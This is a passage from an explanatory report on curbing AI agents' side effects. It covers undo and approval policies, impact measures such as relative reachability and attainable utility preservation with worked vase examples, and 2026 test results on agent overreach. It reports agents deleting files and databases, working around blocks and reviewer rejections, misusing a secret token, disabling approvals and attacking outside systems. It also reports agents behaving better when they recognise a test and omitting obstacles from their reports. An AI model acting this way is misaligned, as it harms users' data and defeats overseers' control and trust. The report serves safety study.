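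A host also can't release several irreversible actions as a single unit. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier and send a signed contract to a client. If the payment goes through and the contract service then fails permanently, the host can't send the contract or take the payment back. It could avoid this only if both services let it prepare an action and confirm it later, which most ordinary services don't. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and reports which actions have already gone through.

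With reliable undo, an agent can edit documents, reorganise folders and delete files in a snapshotted workspace without asking each time. A person should still decide beforehand on:

- messages, publications and web requests that reveal private information
- payments, non-refundable purchases, binding offers and physical actions that nobody can reverse
- changes to live systems where even a short interruption would hurt people
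- new credentials, wider sandbox access, and the deletion of backups or version histories, because these weaken the protection for everything that follows

Standing rules can cover routine cases, such as payments below a limit to a known supplier. The host can hold other actions until the end of the task and then show them on one screen, so that the user sees, for example, a flight and a hotel booking together.

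Undo works best for deletions and overwrites, which are the actions that `destructiveHint` identifies. Many of the actions that still need permission only add something. A host with good undo therefore needs `destructiveHint` less, and has more use for `openWorldHint` and a label that shows whether an action is reversible.

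## Teaching or rewarding agents to avoid side effects

Sandboxes and undo limit the damage from a bad decision. Developers can also try to get the agent to make better decisions, by penalising side effects or training it to be careful. Researchers developed these penalties using simulated robots in tiny rooms, years before language models could call tools. AI companies now train and test their agents for a related kind of caution.

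### The side-effects problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The robot learns by reinforcement, trying actions, receiving a numerical reward and gradually settling on the behaviour that earns the most. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward.

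The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls, sockets and furniture, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. An agent rewarded for only one part of the environment is indifferent to the rest, so it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer really wants something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

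"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests looking for a general solution because side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, for example. Side effects are also likely to be bad on average, since people have often arranged their surroundings the way they like them.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes penalising an agent for changing its environment, using what researchers now call an impact measure. It also proposes penalising the agent's potential influence, but the existing measure of influence, called empowerment, gave odd results. A button that cuts off power to a million houses adds very little to an agent's empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. An agent penalised for empowerment might also destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

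### Relative reachability

In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues' *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), the agent receives this total at every step:

*r* − *β* × *d*

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* is the penalty for side effects, and *β* (beta) is a weight that the designer chooses. The weight allows irreversible changes that the task needs. Breaking a vase by walking into it saves only a little time, so the penalty should outweigh the gain. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty, whereas a ban on all irreversible changes would prevent the agent from making it.

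The penalty compares two states, where a state is a complete description of the environment at one moment:

*d* = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

- *s* is the current state, after the agent's action.
- *s′* is the baseline, the state that the agent's action is compared with. In the recommended version, it is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.
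- *x* stands for each possible state in turn, *N* is the number of states, and Σ adds up the results.
- *R*(*s*; *x*) is the reachability of *x* from *s*. In its simplest form, it is the agent's best chance of ever getting from *s* to *x*. Another form gives a lower value to states that take longer to reach.
- max(…, 0) keeps only the losses, so a state that becomes easier to reach adds nothing.

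The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability over all states.

### The vase in numbers

Suppose that the room has six squares:

| A: start | Vase | B: goal |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Floor | Floor |

The agent moves one square at a time and cannot move diagonally. Going straight through takes two steps and breaks the vase, while going around it takes four. Reaching B earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.1, so without a penalty for side effects, the short path scores 0.8 and the detour scores 0.6.

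This room has 11 possible states. The agent can be on any of the six squares if the vase is broken, but only five if it is whole, because entering the vase's square breaks it. At the start, the agent can reach all 11 states. Breaking the vase makes the five whole-vase states permanently unreachable, so *d* is 5 ÷ 11, or about 0.45. If the agent takes the detour, *d* is 0 at every step.

The 0.45 penalty applies only once, because after that step the vase is broken in the baseline too. The short path scores 0.8 − 0.45 × *β*, and the detour scores 0.6 whatever the value of *β*. A comparable case would be an omelette that also earns 0.8, with the same penalty for breaking the eggs.

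| Weight *β* | Short path, or omelette | Detour | What happens to the vase | Does the agent make the omelette? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | The agent breaks it | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.60 | The agent breaks it | Yes |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.60 | The agent walks round it | Yes |
| 2 | −0.11 | 0.60 | The agent walks round it | No, because doing nothing scores 0 |

The agent spares the vase once *β* exceeds 0.44 and gives up on the omelette once *β* exceeds 1.76. Any weight in between gives sensible behaviour here, but a designer has to find that range without knowing which side effects the agent will come across.

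### Attainable utility preservation

A real environment has far too many states to list, so Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue these goals. They assume that designers will sometimes specify the wrong reward and correct it later, which is too late if the agent has already destroyed something needed for the right goal.

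The formulas are:

adjusted reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty ÷ scale

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

scale = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

- *R*(*s*, *a*) is the task's reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.
- *λ* (lambda) is the weight, which plays the same part as *β*.
- ∅ means doing nothing for one step.
- *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most that the agent could earn in the long run under auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued only that goal. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones.
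- Σ adds up the results for all the auxiliary goals, and the vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses.

Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards.

In the same room, suppose there are two auxiliary goals. One earns a point for every step at which the vase is whole, and the other earns a point for every step spent on B. Rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay. The most that the agent could earn then depends on its first move:

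| First move | Vase goal | B goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 7.29 |
| Step into the vase | 1 | 8.10 |
| Step down, to walk round | 10 | 6.56 |

Stepping into the vase changes the two values by 9 and 0.81, so the penalty is 9.81, or 0.57 after dividing by the scale of 17.29. The first step of the detour has a scaled penalty of only 0.04. Over the whole route, the scaled penalties add up to 0.68 for the short path and 0.18 for the detour, so the agent takes the detour once *λ* exceeds about 0.40. The detour is penalised too because every step makes it easier or harder to get to B.

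The example is easy because one of the auxiliary goals is about the vase. Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary goals at random, and their agents still behaved carefully with as few as five. They tested the agents in five small grid worlds, where side effects could include wedging a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. Their explanation is that breaking something interferes with many goals at once, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

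The penalty counts gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from hiding when its designers are about to switch it off. An agent that hides can achieve more than one that has been switched off, so hiding counts as a gain.

### A graded measure and a yes-or-no label

A tool's author sets `destructiveHint` once, to yes or no, for a kind of action, whereas an impact measure gives a graded score to the consequences of one action in one state. Relative reachability would give a near-zero score to deleting a temporary file, because a program can recreate it, and a higher one to deleting the only copy of a thesis, although `delete_file` has the same label in both cases. It would also penalise sending an email, although the tool only adds a message, because nobody can return to the state in which the recipient hasn't read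 it.

But the score measures change rather than harm. Relative reachability counts every lost state equally, so deleting a large log of old sensor readings could score as badly as deleting the thesis. Neither formula includes whether the agent had permission to act. If an agent cancels a colleague's job and anyone can restart it, the penalty is small, even though the agent shouldn't have touched the job.

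An impact measure also acts earlier than a label, because it changes which action the agent prefers. If the measure is wrong, the agent requests the harmful call and something else has to stop it. A host can use a label to halt a call that the agent has already requested.

### Baselines, offsetting and the need to predict

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives of its own:

| What the penalty compares the present with | What can go wrong |
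|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent prevents changes that other people want |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes the benefit of its own task |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its last action | The penalty misses delayed damage |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A person will eat a dish when it reaches the end of the belt. Eating it is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. The second problem, called offsetting, arises when the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the penalty keeps growing while the vase is intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

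Comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its last action fixes both problems. However, this comparison misses delayed damage. When the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, it is broken in the baseline too. Projecting both states forward, with the agent doing nothing in either, and comparing the futures corrects this. With this correction, relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure avoided all the bad incentives in the grid tests. Krakovna and colleagues call this a bare minimum, since there may be other bad incentives they did not consider.

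Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that stops moving while it carries a heavy box. They suggest using a course of action already known to be safe as the baseline instead. Someone would have to supply one for each kind of task, which brings back some of the manual work that the measures were meant to avoid.

The most serious obstacle for real agents is that projecting the future requires a model of what each action does. One version of AUP learns by trial and error instead, but it needed 6,000 practice runs in each tiny grid. No company would let an agent learn this way on production systems, where its errors could include deleting databases. This version also failed the off-switch test, because it compared outcomes only one step ahead, while disabling the switch prevented a shutdown two steps later, so the measured difference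 was very small.

If an agent wrongly predicts the effects of an action, a penalty calculated from that prediction will also be wrong. If the agent at PocketOS really did guess that its deletion would affect only staging, an impact measure based on that guess would have been low.

The weight *λ* is also hard to set. In the grid worlds, an agent with *λ* above 1 never went to its goal, because reaching it ended the run and the agent could then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This is safer than starting low, but it relies on the agent becoming useful before it becomes dangerous.

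### A version for language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a method similar to AUP to language-model agents. It keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with weaker models that review the agent's actions. The agent proposes several actions, including a cautious default, and the reviewers score each one. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the default's. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus *λ* times the penalty.

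The designer sets a tolerable failure rate, and the system raises *λ* after each failure and lowers it a little after each success. With a target of 5 per cent, one failure raises *λ* by the same amount that 19 successes lower it.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was the default. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed all three patches.

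| How the system chose | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Penalty, with a 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Penalty, with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |

The penalty kept failures close to the target, but with a 5 per cent target the agent solved half as many issues as it did without the penalty, and only slightly more than the default patches solved alone.

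This is a weaker test of impact measures than it may seem, because the penalty reflects the reviewers' reactions rather than changes in the world. The method filters the agent's choices without changing its training. It is better suited to frequent, minor failures than to the loss of a production database, because *λ* rises only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati say that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

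### Training an agent to leave the user's work alone

OpenAI has trained its models in a specific habit instead of penalizing side effects in general. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. An instruction such as "reset the branch" can implicitly call for a command that discards those edits.

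OpenAI had another model play a user who kept making conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent earned a reward for not reverting them. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex CLI for the agent to clarify such conflicts with the user before continuing, and built a test of whether the agent preserves the user's changes.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, and doubted that designers could penalize every such side effect individually. OpenAI was guarding against one particular side effect. A language model may generalize from that more widely than a robot in a gridworld would, because it was trained on a great deal of text about other people's property, but how widely has to be tested.

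Results for later models were mixed. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) collects developers' complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol. Matt Shumer, the head of OthersideAI, reported losing nearly every file on a Mac during a clean-up. Bruno Lemos lost a production database after the agent ran "destructive integration tests" unprompted. In every reported case, the agent had full access and no sandbox, so there was no other safeguard when its training failed. These complaints don't show how often such failures happen, since people rarely post about clean-ups that go well.

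### Testing for overreach

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better in the company's tests. OpenAI trained it to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in realistic workplace applications, such as email and project management. The instructions were ambiguous, the permissions were complex and many items looked alike, but every task had a safe route to completion. These are some of the launch results, in per cent:

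| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Private data sent out | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

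The policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate but made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra did better without the policy than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it, and took no destructive actions in this test. Its remaining failures were mainly payments, leaks and messages, which MCP's destructive label does not necessarily cover.

Unlike a host's permission prompt, the policy leads to a question only if the model recognises that the situation calls for one.

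OpenAI also tested what the models do when something blocks them, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work around the barrier in 64 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19 per cent. When Codex's reviewing model had rejected an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the rejection in 5 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training GPT-6 Astra, so the model could not have been trained on them. Most of the barriers in the first test were low-stakes, but an agent that tries to work around about one barrier in five should still be supervised.

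To estimate how GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra behave in ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its staff and had each model continue them from the same point, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor graded each continuation and flagged 73 of Sol's (about one in 740) and 34 of Astra's (about one in 1,600) for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

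Two of GPT-6 Astra's flagged actions resemble failures described earlier. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. When asked to set up an hourly helper for fixing code, it gave the helper access to every available action in the connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions. It was flagged for searching for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol was, but less often for most other kinds of behavior.

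These scores may be too favourable to the newer model if it behaves better when it recognises a test. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap in serious flags remained when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such signs, but a model can also recognise a test without any sign of it in its reasoning. OpenAI cautions that a test without failures doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

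The UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, found more serious behaviour when it gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which the internet appeared to be accessible. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model often tried to ask for permission (81 per cent), but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies (27 per cent). Training had taught it to ask, but nothing made it wait for a person's answer, as a fail-closed host would have.

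OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, followed in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those with agents, but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. This is a problem for anyone who uses an agent's closing message to decide whether to check its work. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is falling behind on alignment, because alignment gets harder and tests become more misleading as models improve.

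### When the task succeeds and something else breaks

Most tests of agents check only whether the agent finished the task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calls a run a "harmful success" when the agent completes a harmless request but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. These runs are especially risky because a user who sees that the task is finished has little reason to look for damage.

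*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often this happens in office work. Its benchmark has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each containing a trap such as an ambiguous request or a wrong item that looks like the right one. A program, rather than another model, checks the record of each run against fixed rules to determine whether the agent met the goal and whether it had authority for every change.

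Across 11 leading models, 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs included an unauthorised change or message. Among runs that met the goal, the share was 12.8 per cent, so a user who checked only the requested result would miss an unauthorised change or message in about one of every eight successful runs. The rate was about twice as high for tasks that involved several tools or interdependent items as for tasks with independent items.

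The researchers designed every task around a trap, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The differences between the traps are more informative. Agents overstepped in 38.8 per cent of runs with ambiguous requests, but in 8.4 per cent on average with the other traps. Agents could overstep less often on ambiguous requests by asking the user what they meant.
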